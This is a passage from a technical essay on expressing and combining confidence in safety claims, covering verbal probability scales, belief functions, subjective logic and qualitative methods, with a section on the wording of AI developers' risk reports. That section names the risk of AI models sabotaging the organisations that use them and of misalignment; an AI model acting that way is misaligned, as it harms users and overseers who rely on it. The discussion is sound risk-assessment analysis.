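The two lists define ordinary words differently. An event with a 15% chance is "unlikely" to a climate scientist and "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a result with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", whereas ICD 203's ranges meet only at their endpoints. Neither list spaces its terms equally. In ICD 203, the midpoints of "almost certain" and "very likely" are 9.5 percentage points apart, and those of "very likely" and "likely" are 20 points apart.

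Both organisations keep probability separate from the strength of the evidence. The IPCC rates the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts on a second scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, and tells its authors not to read those words as probabilities. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability phrase in the same sentence.

A codebook makes the meaning of an average clearer, but its ranges can still be too wide to determine which claim ranks higher. Suppose the five assessors had used ICD 203, and all five had called claim A "likely", while two had given claim B "almost no chance" and three had called it "almost certain". The average probability would then be between 55% and 80% for A, and between 57.4% and 61.4% for B. A has the higher average if each range is replaced by its midpoint, but its actual average could be lower than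 B's.

These codebooks are also too coarse for many safety claims. The highest IPCC phrase begins at 99%, so it covers both a 1 in 100 and a 1 in a million chance that a claim is false. An assessor whose acceptance threshold is 99% would give every acceptable claim the same phrase. A safety codebook would need several more phrases above 99%, where people have little practice in telling probabilities apart.

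### How people read probability words

Early in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro, and wrote that it had a "fair chance" of success. David Gray, the general in charge of the review, later said he had meant about a 30 percent chance. But President Kennedy received the phrase without a number, and it can easily be read as encouragement. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs that April and surrendered within three days. Planners had changed the landing site and much else after the review, so the phrase was at most one cause of the failure.

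Bloomfield and Rushby cite this case in favour of numbers and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 against them. Engineers expressed serious worries in words about the shuttle's rubber seals in cold weather, while managers relied on reassuring numerical estimates. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. A precise number that nobody has good grounds for can therefore mislead at least as badly as a vague phrase.

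People who agree on a phrase may still disagree about its meaning. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, gave an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951, his team had written that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. His colleagues had all approved the text, but when he asked what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. An online survey of about 1,700 members of the public by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin (2018) found a similar spread, with readings of "real possibility" running from roughly 20% to 80%.

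Researchers have tested the IPCC's phrases more carefully. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers sentences from the 2007 climate report and asked what probabilities the phrases conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the official list of meanings, and others saw a numerical range inside each sentence. People tended to read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even with the list available. Their readings also varied with their beliefs about climate change. Printing the range in the sentence brought the readings closer to the official meanings.

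Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2014 with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, and found the same pattern. The numerical ranges also made readings more alike across languages, which would matter to a company whose assessors work in several countries.

Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the American intelligence codebook in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*. They divided 924 people into four groups. One saw the range in brackets after each phrase, one could hover over the phrase to see the range, one could open the full table in a new window, and one had no guide. Readings agreed with the codebook 32% of the time with no guide and 66% of the time with the range in brackets. The other two formats did not substantially improve agreement.

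A codebook therefore narrows the spread of interpretations mainly when people see the numbers as they read the word. Even then, about a third of readings in the Wintle experiment fell outside the printed range. Safety assessors may do better, because they choose the word themselves and can receive training, whereas most participants in these experiments were members of the public interpreting someone else's sentence. A simple precaution is to print the range beside each option on the rating form instead of in an appendix to the company's procedures.

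### When the scores are justified

People who use numerical scores can reply that theirs are not arbitrary, because the organisation has agreed on them or a study has measured them. If this is true, it answers the objection that different scores could reverse the result. Once there are grounds for putting "tolerable" at 0.667, it no longer matters that 0.5 would give a different answer.

Assessors and analysts have to agree on the range for each word before the assessors give their ratings. If the assessors choose "tolerable" knowing that it means a probability between 0.6 and 0.75, the analyst can use that range. If an analyst assigns the range afterwards, only the analysts have agreed to it. The assessors also have to follow the agreement. An organisation could check this by asking them for both a word and a number on some practice claims and seeing whether each number falls in the range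 for its word. Assessors who can do this reliably could give only the number, which would keep more detail.

Measurement starts from how assessors already use the words. Researchers can ask them to place each word on a line from 0 to 1, or can fit scores to their judgements by experiment, as Cyra and Górski did for a method that the next section covers. The scores should be stable when the same person repeats the exercise, and similar from person to person. If half the assessors put "tolerable" at 0.5 and the other half at 0.8, the mean of 0.65 describes none of them, and it falls just on the side of the 0.6 break-even point that favours claim A. It would be better to convert each assessor's words with that assessor's own scores. (Fuzzy sets, which belong with the methods that keep the categories, allow a word to fit some numbers better than others.)

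When the scores are meant to express how good a result is, decision theory offers a way to measure them. The person responsible for the release compares a claim that is certain to deserve "tolerable" with a gamble that gives "acceptable" with probability p and "rejectable" otherwise. The score for "tolerable" is the value of p at which the two options seem equally good. Someone who would gamble only with at least an 80% chance of "acceptable" has a score of 0.8, which puts claim A ahead. The score depends on the losses at stake, so claims A and B may need different scores.

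An analyst without such evidence can still publish the break-even point, for example "Claim A has the higher average if 'tolerable' is worth more than 0.6." That sentence summarizes the comparison completely and correctly, and readers can decide whether they accept the condition. More claims and words mean more conditions to report, but the analyst can recalculate the ranking under many sets of scores and say which results change. Using medians avoids having to choose scores, but a median ignores how far apart the other ratings are.

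### The wording of AI developers' risk reports

Developers of frontier AI models also rate safety claims in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) summarises four catastrophic risks in a table. It rates the risk that AI models sabotage the organisations that use them as "very low but not negligible", and gives the same rating to the risk that people use the models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rates the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risk from novel weapons as "low", with "substantial uncertainty". The table gives no probabilities for these phrases.

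A footnote does attach a number to a different phrase. The sabotage section focuses on events that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example a proportional increase of 50% or more. Because this figure is relative, the absolute increase depends on the starting risk. A 50% increase would raise a 1% chance of catastrophe to 1.5%, which is a hundred times the absolute increase from raising a 0.01% chance to 0.015%.

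METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed two of the ratings. METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting subclaims weak. Its agreement relied partly on the model having by then been in public use for weeks without a major incident. On automated research, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support "very low". The second review is useful without a number because it criticises the argument. The agreement in the first is harder to interpret, because one organisation could sincerely use the phrase to mean a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 100,000.

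Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, again rated the risk as very low, but higher than before. "Very low" therefore covers at least two levels of risk that the company can tell apart. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the system card for its next models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the summary had described the alignment risk as "low" while the body described it as "very low".

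In August the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the argument for the main category of risk led to "very low", but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased.

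This adjustment can be sensible because the report treats risk as expected harm. Doubt about an argument adds to that risk, as it did in the Sizewell calculation. If an assessor's best guess for the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100, the overall probability is nearly 11 times the best guess. But a reader who sees only that "very low" has become "low" cannot tell whether the models have become more dangerous or the company has become less sure of its argument.

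Thezvi adds that the company rated one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", so the total could not have been "very low". This follows from the order of the words alone, because a total is at least as large as each of its parts. Working out whether several "low" risks add up to a "moderate" one requires more information than the order.

One can reasonably argue for leaving the numbers out. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic explains that the company prefers "risk report" because "safety case" suggests rigorous methods built on decades of frequency statistics, which AI safety does not yet have. Any probability of catastrophe would have to rest on judgement, and readers might mistake it for a measurement. Graydon and Holloway give the same warning about numerical confidence in general.

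Intelligence analysts face a similar lack of statistics when they assess a possible invasion or coup, but ICD 203 gives their phrases numerical ranges. An AI developer could likewise define "very low" as, say, a chance below 1 in 1,000, and label that figure as a judgement. The developer would also have to specify the outcome and the period, since a chance of 1 in 1,000 per month comes to about 1 in 84 over a year.

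## Belief functions and subjective logic: separating doubt from missing evidence

Even a well-chosen probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose claim A is that the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to brake. One assessor has not yet opened any test reports and says 0.5 because they have no reason to lean either way. Another has read a thick file in which the simulator results favour the claim about as strongly as the track tests count against it, and also says 0.5. The developer should respond to a lack of evidence by running tests, and to conflicting evidence by finding out why the simulator and the track disagree.

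Probability theory can express the difference, but only with more than one number. A full probability distribution over the detector's miss rate would show that another test result may move the newcomer's 0.5 a long way but will barely move the colleague's. Few assessors can draw such a distribution by hand. Belief functions are simpler to use. The assessor divides one unit of belief between the claim and its opposite, and may leave part of it uncommitted.

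### Belief, plausibility and the opinion triangle

The theory of belief functions is often called Dempster–Shafer theory, after the statistician Arthur Dempster, who introduced the idea in 1967, and Glenn Shafer, who extended it in 1976. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) illustrates it with an indicator light that is either on or off. An observer might assign a belief of 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and the remaining 0.3 to "on or off". These amounts are called masses. The observer does not split the 0.3 between the two states because the evidence gives no basis for dividing it.

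Two quantities follow from the masses:

- The belief in a statement, Bel, is the total mass on possibilities that guarantee it. For "on", this is 0.2.
- The plausibility of a statement, Pl, is the total mass on possibilities compatible with it. For "on", this is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

A safety claim is either true or false, so three numbers describe an assessor's opinion of it: belief b, disbelief d and uncommitted belief u, with b + d + u = 1. Then Bel = b and Pl = b + u = 1 − d. An ordinary probability is the special case u = 0, where belief equals plausibility. The newcomer's opinion (b, d, u) of claim A is (0, 0, 1), and the colleague's might be (0.45, 0.45, 0.10).

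Audun Jøsang, who developed a related calculus called subjective logic, draws each opinion as a point in a triangle. The bottom corners stand for total disbelief and total belief, and the top corner for no commitment at all. The newcomer's opinion is at the top, the colleague's is just above the middle of the base, and ordinary probabilities lie along the base itself. To turn a point back into a single probability, Jøsang uses a base rate a, which is the probability someone would give the claim before seeing any evidence:

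expected probability = b + a·u.

With a = 0.5, both assessors are back at 0.5. The extra information survives only if people report all three numbers.

### Cyra and Górski's two scales

Asking an engineer for three numbers that add up to one is awkward. Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, ask for two verbal ratings instead. The first is a decision, chosen from the same four words that the five assessors of the pedestrian detector used. The second is confidence in that decision, from "lack of confidence" through "very low", "low", "high" and "very high" to "for sure". Confidence here means the share of belief that the assessor has committed for or against the claim, so someone can be fully confident that a claim is rejectable.

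An assessor with no relevant evidence picks "lack of confidence" and stops. Otherwise, the assessor chooses the decision word by comparing the evidence for and against the claim, then judges how much more evidence it would take to be sure of that decision. In the accompanying software, the assessor can also drag a marker around the triangle and see the words change.

To begin with, Cyra and Górski space both scales evenly from 0 to 1. The decision score, Dec, determines how the committed share, Conf, divides between belief and disbelief:

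Bel = Conf × Dec

Pl = 1 − Conf × (1 − Dec)

"With high confidence tolerable" has Conf = 0.6 and Dec = 2/3. Belief is therefore 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, plausibility is 1 − 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.8, disbelief is 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 is uncommitted. Other combinations work the same way:

| Rating | Belief | Disbelief | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| For sure tolerable | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| With high confidence tolerable | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
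| With very low confidence tolerable | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| With very high confidence acceptable | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| With high confidence opposable | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lack of confidence | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The decision word makes no difference when confidence is zero, so the 24 combinations of words come to 21 distinct opinions.

Cyra and Górski give the example of a claim that the devices in a health-advice system conform to the European directive on medical devices. If the evidence is good but nobody has completed the formal certification, they suggest rating the claim "with very high confidence acceptable". If the devices meet most of the requirements but fail a significant one, and the evidence is substantial but incomplete, they suggest "with high confidence opposable".

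All five assessors called claim A "tolerable", which scored 0.667 under equal spacing regardless of how much they knew. With the confidence scale, "for sure tolerable" means that the evidence is complete and somewhat mixed, while "with very low confidence tolerable" means that most of it is missing. Cyra and Górski describe plausibility as the highest belief that new evidence could produce. If the acceptance threshold is 0.90, a claim with a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1 is worth further testing, but a claim with a plausibility of 0.8 cannot reach the threshold through favourable new tests alone. The developer would have to improve the detector or show that some of the adverse evidence was wrong.

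### The calibration experiment

Cyra and Górski had no evidence that equal spacing was right, so they tried to find better scores by experiment. They recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology, who had attended a two-hour lecture on this kind of argument. Each student received five simple arguments, each with ten random sets of ratings for the supporting points, and rated the conclusion for each set, giving 50 ratings in total. The student then repeated ten of them as a check on consistency.

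The students worked in three groups, each with a different rule for reaching the conclusion. In one group, several independent arguments supported the same claim. In another, each supporting point covered part of the claim, and in the last, every point was necessary. Cyra and Górski dropped students who had left answers out, one who had cheated on the consistency check, and some whose ratings seemed unreasonable, such as accepting with high confidence a conclusion whose premises were rejectable with high confidence. That left 24 questionnaires. For each rule separately, they then fitted four scores for the confidence words and two for the decision words, so that the rule's results matched the students' ratings as closely as possible.

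The table gives typical differences (root mean square), measured in steps on the scale:

| Type of argument | Usable questionnaires | Repeated ratings: confidence | Repeated ratings: decision | Fitted rule's error: confidence | Fitted rule's error: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent arguments | 8 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Each point covers a part | 10 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
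| Every point necessary | 6 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Students who rated the same conclusion twice typically differed from themselves by 0.6 to 1.0 step, and the fitted rules missed their ratings by 0.7 to 1.1. Cyra and Górski overstate the rules' performance when they conclude from these figures that the rules did as well as the data allowed. If a student's two ratings each contain a random error of size σ, the difference between them is about √2 × σ, while a perfect rule would miss each rating by σ. For confidence in the group with independent arguments, a perfect rule would have missed by about 1.03/√2 = 0.73 of a step, but the fitted rule missed by 1.06. Some of that gap may reflect disagreement between students, which no common rule could remove.

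The researchers also measured the errors on the same ratings they had used to fit the scores, so the result shows how closely the formulas can match this group of students. With six adjustable scores and at least 300 ratings for each rule, chance patterns in individual answers probably contributed little to the fit. But each set of scores is based on six to ten people and a few short arguments, and a test on students left out of the fitting would have shown whether the scores apply to other people. Cyra and Górski also do not report the errors for equally spaced scores, so it is unclear how much the fitting helped.

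Fitting each rule separately can also give "high confidence" one score where independent arguments support the same claim and another where every point is necessary, although the assessor presumably means the same thing by it in both places. The scores then depend on how people reason with the rules as much as on what they mean by the words.

### Combining two opinions

A safety case often contains two separate lines of evidence for the same claim, such as simulations and track tests. Dempster proposed a rule for combining them. Multiply each part of one opinion by each part of the other, and collect the products according to what they jointly support:

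- for the claim: b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂
- against the claim: d₁d₂ + d₁u₂ + u₁d₂
- uncommitted: u₁u₂
- conflict: K = b₁d₂ + d₁b₂.

These four amounts add up to one. The term b₁u₂, for instance, counts towards the claim because one source supports it and the other leaves the question open. The conflict K does not naturally belong to any of the other three amounts, since a claim cannot be both true and false. Dempster's rule drops it and divides the other amounts by 1 − K so that they add up to one again. Ronald Yager's version, which Cyra and Górski use, adds K to the uncommitted belief.

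Two ratings of "with high confidence acceptable", each (0.6, 0, 0.4), do not conflict, so both rules give a belief of 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84 and leave 0.16 uncommitted. The nearest rating is "with very high confidence acceptable", as Cyra and Górski report for the same example.

If one source instead says "with high confidence rejectable", or (0, 0.6, 0.4), the products are 0.24 for the claim, 0.24 against, 0.16 uncommitted and 0.36 in conflict. Yager's rule gives (0.24, 0.24, 0.52). Cyra and Górski say the result in such a case would be "lack of confidence". With evenly spaced values for the words, their formulas instead give a committed share of 0.48, closest to "low confidence", and a decision score of 0.5, halfway between "opposable" and "tolerable". In general, two directly opposed ratings with the same confidence c leave a committed share of 2c(1 − c), which is zero only if both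 assessors are completely sure or neither has committed anything. A fitted score for "high confidence" close to 1 could bring the calculation nearer to the verbal result, but the paper does not show the arithmetic.

The 0.52 also combines 0.16 from missing evidence with 0.36 from conflict, which belief functions are supposed to keep separate. A developer who sees 0.52 uncommitted might order more tests when they need to find out why the two sources disagree. An analyst can avoid this by reporting K as a fourth number.

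Another practical drawback of Yager's rule is that the result can depend on the order of combination. If a third source agrees with the favourable one, combining the opposed pair first gives a final belief of 0.55, while combining the agreeing pair first gives 0.34. Multiplying all three opinions together before reassigning the conflict avoids the problem and gives 0.34. Dempster's rule gives the same result in any order.

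The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh. Two doctors examine a patient. One assigns a belief of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and the product of their beliefs in it is 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides by the remaining 0.0001, giving a belief of 1 in the tumour, even though each doctor thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule instead leaves the conflicting 0.9999 uncommitted.

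Defenders of the rule can point out that each doctor ruled out the other's main diagnosis. If both diagnoses are impossible, only the tumour remains, and multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same result. If each doctor instead moves 0.01 from the main diagnosis to "uncommitted", Dempster's rule gives 0.49 to meningitis, 0.49 to concussion and only 0.015 to the tumour. The example is therefore mostly a warning about opinions that leave no room for error. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, calls the rule the theory's most controversial part, but argues that Zadeh's broader doubts about combining evidence do not apply if the masses are interpreted differently.

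Dempster's rule can mislead in a different way when a claim is simply true or false. If one expert's opinion is (0.99, 0.01, 0) and another's is (0.01, 0.99, 0), the rule gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). This looks like balanced evidence, but the rule has discarded 98% of the total mass as conflict. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) surveys alternative rules that differ in how they treat such disagreement.

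All these calculations assume that the sources are independent. If all five assessors read the same test report and rate a claim "with high confidence acceptable", the formula gives a belief of 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99, even though there is only one report.

### Surveys of safety experts

Much of the later work comes from LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. In 2015, Guiochet and colleagues started with a simpler model. They assumed that the evidence at the bottom of a safety case could not be false, which fixes its disbelief at zero, and they used "confidence" to mean belief alone. The rating "for sure rejectable" has full confidence by Cyra and Górski's definition but none by this one, so anyone comparing figures from different papers has to check how each defines confidence. The 2015 model also distinguished doubt about whether a test is trustworthy from doubt about whether it is appropriate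 for the claim. For example, a flawless test on clear roads provides little evidence about driving in fog.

Wang, Guiochet and Motet's *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* (2017) converts experts' decisions and confidence levels for the lowest-level claims into belief functions, and reports a preliminary validation through a survey of safety experts. European railway standards propose techniques for building safe systems without explaining how the techniques achieve the high-level safety objectives. For *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* (2018), Wang and colleagues wrote out the missing argument and surveyed safety experts to estimate how much confidence its parts deserve. The answers record experts' opinions of the techniques, and checking whether those opinions are right would require comparing them with the safety records of the resulting systems.

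Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet refined how experts are questioned in *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions* (2021) and again in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (2024). The 2024 paper also offers a version without numbers, which is covered with the methods that keep the categories. Diemert and Weber describe the inputs in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026). For each piece of evidence, the expert picks a decision and a confidence level, both on five-point scales. For each step in the argument, the expert judges how strongly a supporting point would count for the conclusion if it were true, and how strongly it would count against it if it were false.

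The last two judgements can differ a great deal. For example, claim A might be supported by a test result that the detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. If the result is false and the detector misses far more, there is strong reason to doubt claim A. If it is true, the detector may still recognise people too late for the car to stop. An expert could not express this difference by giving the link a single strength.

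The extra questions take time. For an argument with about 350 elements, Diemert and Weber estimate 26 hours of work with the Toulouse method, 14 with a method based on Bayesian networks, and 13 with their own. They chose the times per decision by intuition and call the results rough illustrations. Most of the difference comes from their assumption that each rating of evidence takes five minutes. The Toulouse method requires both a decision and a confidence level for each of 132 pieces of evidence, and the second rating adds 11 hours. An expert who has just read a test report to choose a decision can probably choose a confidence level in much less than five more minutes, so the true gap may be small.

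Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning*, also apply the approach to machine learning. They use it at the start of a project, when the team has only a template for the safety case, with several possible ways to support each claim. The choice is difficult for robust machine learning because the techniques are numerous and at different stages of maturity. Experts judge the uncertainty both qualitatively and quantitatively, and the team can use the results to decide whether a technique is worth pursuing. Most of the belief should be uncommitted at that stage because nobody has tested the product yet. A single probability would hide this, so the method is well suited to early planning.

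### Opinions from test counts

Experts' words are only one source of opinions. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use Jøsang's subjective logic, which can also start from counts. Take r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, add a constant W, and call the total N. The opinion is then

b = r/N, d = s/N, u = W/N.

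The constant W, usually 2, controls how quickly uncommitted belief shrinks as evidence accumulates. With no observations, the opinion is (0, 0, 1). With 50 observations for the claim and 50 against, it is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), so the formula distinguishes a lack of evidence from balanced evidence. Each opinion also corresponds to a Beta probability distribution, which is wide when there are few observations and narrow when there are many, so subjective logic is a convenient notation for distributions that assessors find hard to draw.

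Subjective logic usually combines independent sources by cumulative fusion, which in effect adds up their observations. With W = 2, an opinion of (0.6, 0, 0.4) corresponds to three favourable observations. Two such opinions together correspond to six, which gives a belief of 6/8 = 0.75 instead of the 0.84 from the other rules.

| Rule | Two opinions in favour | One in favour, one against |
|---|---|---|
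| Dempster | (0.84, 0, 0.16) | (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) |
| Yager | (0.84, 0, 0.16) | (0.24, 0.24, 0.52) |
| Cumulative fusion | (0.75, 0, 0.25) | (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) |

For sources that share evidence, Herd and colleagues recommend averaging fusion, which would leave two identical opinions at (0.6, 0, 0.4). The analyst has to decide which sources are independent. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that sources in real safety cases are often not independent, for instance when several performance figures come from the same data set or model.

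Their main contribution is to treat every part of a safety case as an opinion, including the links between the parts. In their example, each link has an opinion of (0.95, 0, 0.05). Even when all the evidence is completely certain, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because three links in a row multiply to 0.95³. With more realistic evidence, including one item at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the opinion of the top claim is (0.74, 0.05, 0.21). A reviewer can use these numbers to see whether the weakness lies in the evidence or in the reasoning. But Herd and colleagues chose the 0.95 themselves for illustration, and they leave open how experts should arrive at such values.

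Opinions calculated from counts can also be misleading. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, study a neural network that finds traffic cones around road works. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. The formula turns this into an opinion of (0.956, 0.043, 0.001) about the claim that the model performs well. The uncommitted share, u, is only 0.001 because it depends only on the number of observations. Herd and Heinemann raise u by hand to allow for possible faults in the data set, but the size of that adjustment is again a matter of judgement.

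A deeper problem is that the 0.956 measures the network's reliability, which Bloomfield and Rushby warn against confusing with confidence in a claim. If the test images represent real use, these tests make it almost certain that the network would meet a required detection rate of at least 93%, and almost certain that it would fail a requirement of 99%. The formula gives a belief of 0.956 in both cases. An analyst can avoid this error by calculating the probability that the detection rate meets the requirement, and using that as the opinion about the claim.

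### Updating an opinion on the road

Herd and Heinemann mainly aim to keep such opinions up to date while the system operates. They attach safety performance indicators to claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold that signals trouble. For the cone detector, a camera frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Every ten frames, the software counts the violations, turns the counts into an opinion and fuses it with the existing opinion about the claim. It then penalizes the claim by moving belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations.

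Each violation therefore counts twice, once in the fusion and once in the penalty. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that they depart from Bayes' rule here to get a prompt warning. Suppose the cone detector, starting from its test results, fails in ten frames in a row. Adding the counts alone would lower the belief from 0.956 to 0.952. The opinion from those ten frames has a disbelief of 10/12, and if the penalty moves that share out of the belief, only 0.16 is left. An operator would notice such a drop immediately, but 0.16 is not a sensible estimate of the chance that the detector is adequate, so it is better to treat the result as an alarm than as a probability.

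Herd and Heinemann want any violation to reduce confidence at once, but confidence can still rise because the fusion step also counts the good frames. Suppose a weakly supported claim starts with belief 0.6, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.4, and ten new frames include one violation. Fusion raises the belief to 0.80, and the penalty then reduces it by a twelfth to 0.73, which is still higher than before. This happens when the initial uncertainty is high, as it often will be for a new system.

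In simulated drives, the method behaved broadly as intended. Belief fell when the detector missed several cones, probably because some hid others from view, and then recovered slowly. A short night-time drive left more belief uncommitted because it supplied little evidence. The simulator provided the position of every cone, but a car on a real road would need another way to tell when its detector had missed one. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although consecutive frames usually show much the same scene. Herd and Heinemann plan to model that dependence.

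### What the three numbers still mix

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) describe the idea behind calculations of this kind, which is that the assessor can treat a claim as true if the belief in it exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. That makes sense only if the number measures belief that the claim is true. In one of Cyra and Górski's examples, a step in an argument covers the four major channels through which a system receives information but leaves out some less important ones that a formal review identified. Cyra and Górski rate the step "for sure tolerable", which translates into a belief of 0.67 and a disbelief of 0.33. Since the assessor has no doubt about which channels exist or which ones the argument covers, the 0.67 measures how close that coverage is to adequate. Yet it is then used in the formulas as support for a statement that is either true or false.

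Both rules can change a rating on which all the assessors agree. Suppose all five assessors of the pedestrian detector rate claim A "for sure tolerable", and an analyst treats them as independent. Dempster's rule raises the 2-to-1 balance in favour to the fifth power, 32 to 1, giving a belief of 0.97. The nearest rating is "for sure acceptable", which none of the assessors chose. Yager's rule, applied to all five ratings at once, treats most of the product as conflict and leaves 0.86 uncommitted. The nearest rating is then "with very low confidence acceptable", even though all five assessors were completely sure and gave the same rating.

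The analyst could reasonably have averaged the ratings if they were judgements of adequacy. But the analyst cannot tell from "tolerable" whether an assessor meant that the claim is nearly good enough or that the evidence for it is mixed. Writing one subclaim about whether a criterion is reasonable and another about whether the system meets it, as Waymo does, would remove this ambiguity. Belief functions suit the second subclaim because it is either true or false.

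## Methods that keep the categories

When an assessor rates a claim "with high confidence tolerable", someone has to turn those words into 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40 before belief functions can use them. In *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* (2022), Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet object that such numbers are often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs". They and others have proposed methods that work directly with the categories.

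A method of this kind should give the same answer under any relabelling that preserves the order of the words. Ideally, it should also let evidence accumulate. Most people would think a claim better supported if several unrelated tests each gave it moderate support than if only one did.

### Minimum and maximum

Ratings such as "weak" and "moderate" can be ranked but not added. Qualitative belief functions use only this ranking, replacing the product with the minimum and the sum with the maximum.

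These methods are based on the theory of qualitative capacities. *Qualitative capacities* defines a qualitative capacity as a function that gives every set of possibilities a level on a finite ordered scale and never gives a set a lower level than any of its subsets. On a scale of "none", "weak", "moderate", "strong" and "full", an assessor of a safety claim might give "moderate" to "true", "none" to "false" and "full" to "true or false". Numerical masses have to add up to one, but here it is enough for at least one level to reach the top of the scale.

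Two sources combine much as they do under Dempster's rule. Let s₁ and s₂ be the levels that the sources give to "true", and u₁ and u₂ the levels they give to "true or false". The combined support for the claim is

max( min(s₁, s₂), min(s₁, u₂), min(u₁, s₂) ).

Suppose track tests and simulations each give "moderate" support to claim A (that the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to brake) and "full" support to "true or false". All three minimums are "moderate", so the result is "moderate". In the same situation, Dempster's rule combined two beliefs of 0.6 into 0.84. When u₁ and u₂ are both "full", the formula reduces to the larger of s₁ and s₂, so a hundred moderate sources give no more support than one.

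Idmessaoud and colleagues (2024) adapt both the calculation and the questions for experts to this framework, so that verbal ratings can be combined throughout a whole argument. In a simple invented example, the track tests are "strong" evidence, but their link to claim A is only "moderate", so this route gives the lower of the two ratings, "moderate". The simulations are also "strong" evidence, but their link to the claim is "weak", so this route gives "weak". If either route is enough to establish claim A, its support is the maximum of the two results, "moderate". If the claim needs both routes, its support is the minimum, "weak".

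Minimum and maximum pass the relabelling test, because the lower of two words stays lower under any scores that keep the order. But the words being compared must all belong to one scale. The invented step compared the strength of evidence with the strength of a link, and the assessors never said that "strong" evidence is equivalent to a "strong" link. If a "moderate" link ranked equal to "strong" evidence, the track tests would give claim A "strong" support. Matching two scales assumes less than fixing the distances between words, but it still needs to be justified.

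Dubois, Faux and colleagues (2021) warn in *Qualitative Capacities and Their Informational Comparison* that qualitative versions of belief-function ideas do not always keep the meaning or behaviour of the originals. The failure to accumulate is one such change, and taking the minimum causes another. Suppose the top claim needs ten subclaims, of which nine are "tolerable" and one is "opposable". If the team spends a year raising the nine to "acceptable", the top claim is still "opposable", the same rating it would have if all ten subclaims were "opposable".

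An analyst can recover some of the lost detail without using numbers. The analyst sorts each set of ratings from worst to best, compares the worst ratings, and moves on to the next worst whenever there is a tie. Decision theorists call this rule leximin. It depends only on the order of the words, and it would show the team's year of work as an improvement. However, it only compares sets of the same size and doesn't give the top claim a rating.

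### Three-valued logic

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, cut the scale down to "true", "false" and "uncertain". An assessor may call a claim true or false only when the knowledge behind it is strong, which requires all of the following:

- The evidence points consistently in one direction, and there is enough of it.
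- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- Its source has no conflict of interest, or another trusted party has verified it.
- People obtained it by a recognised method, correctly applied, or independent experts have approved a new one.

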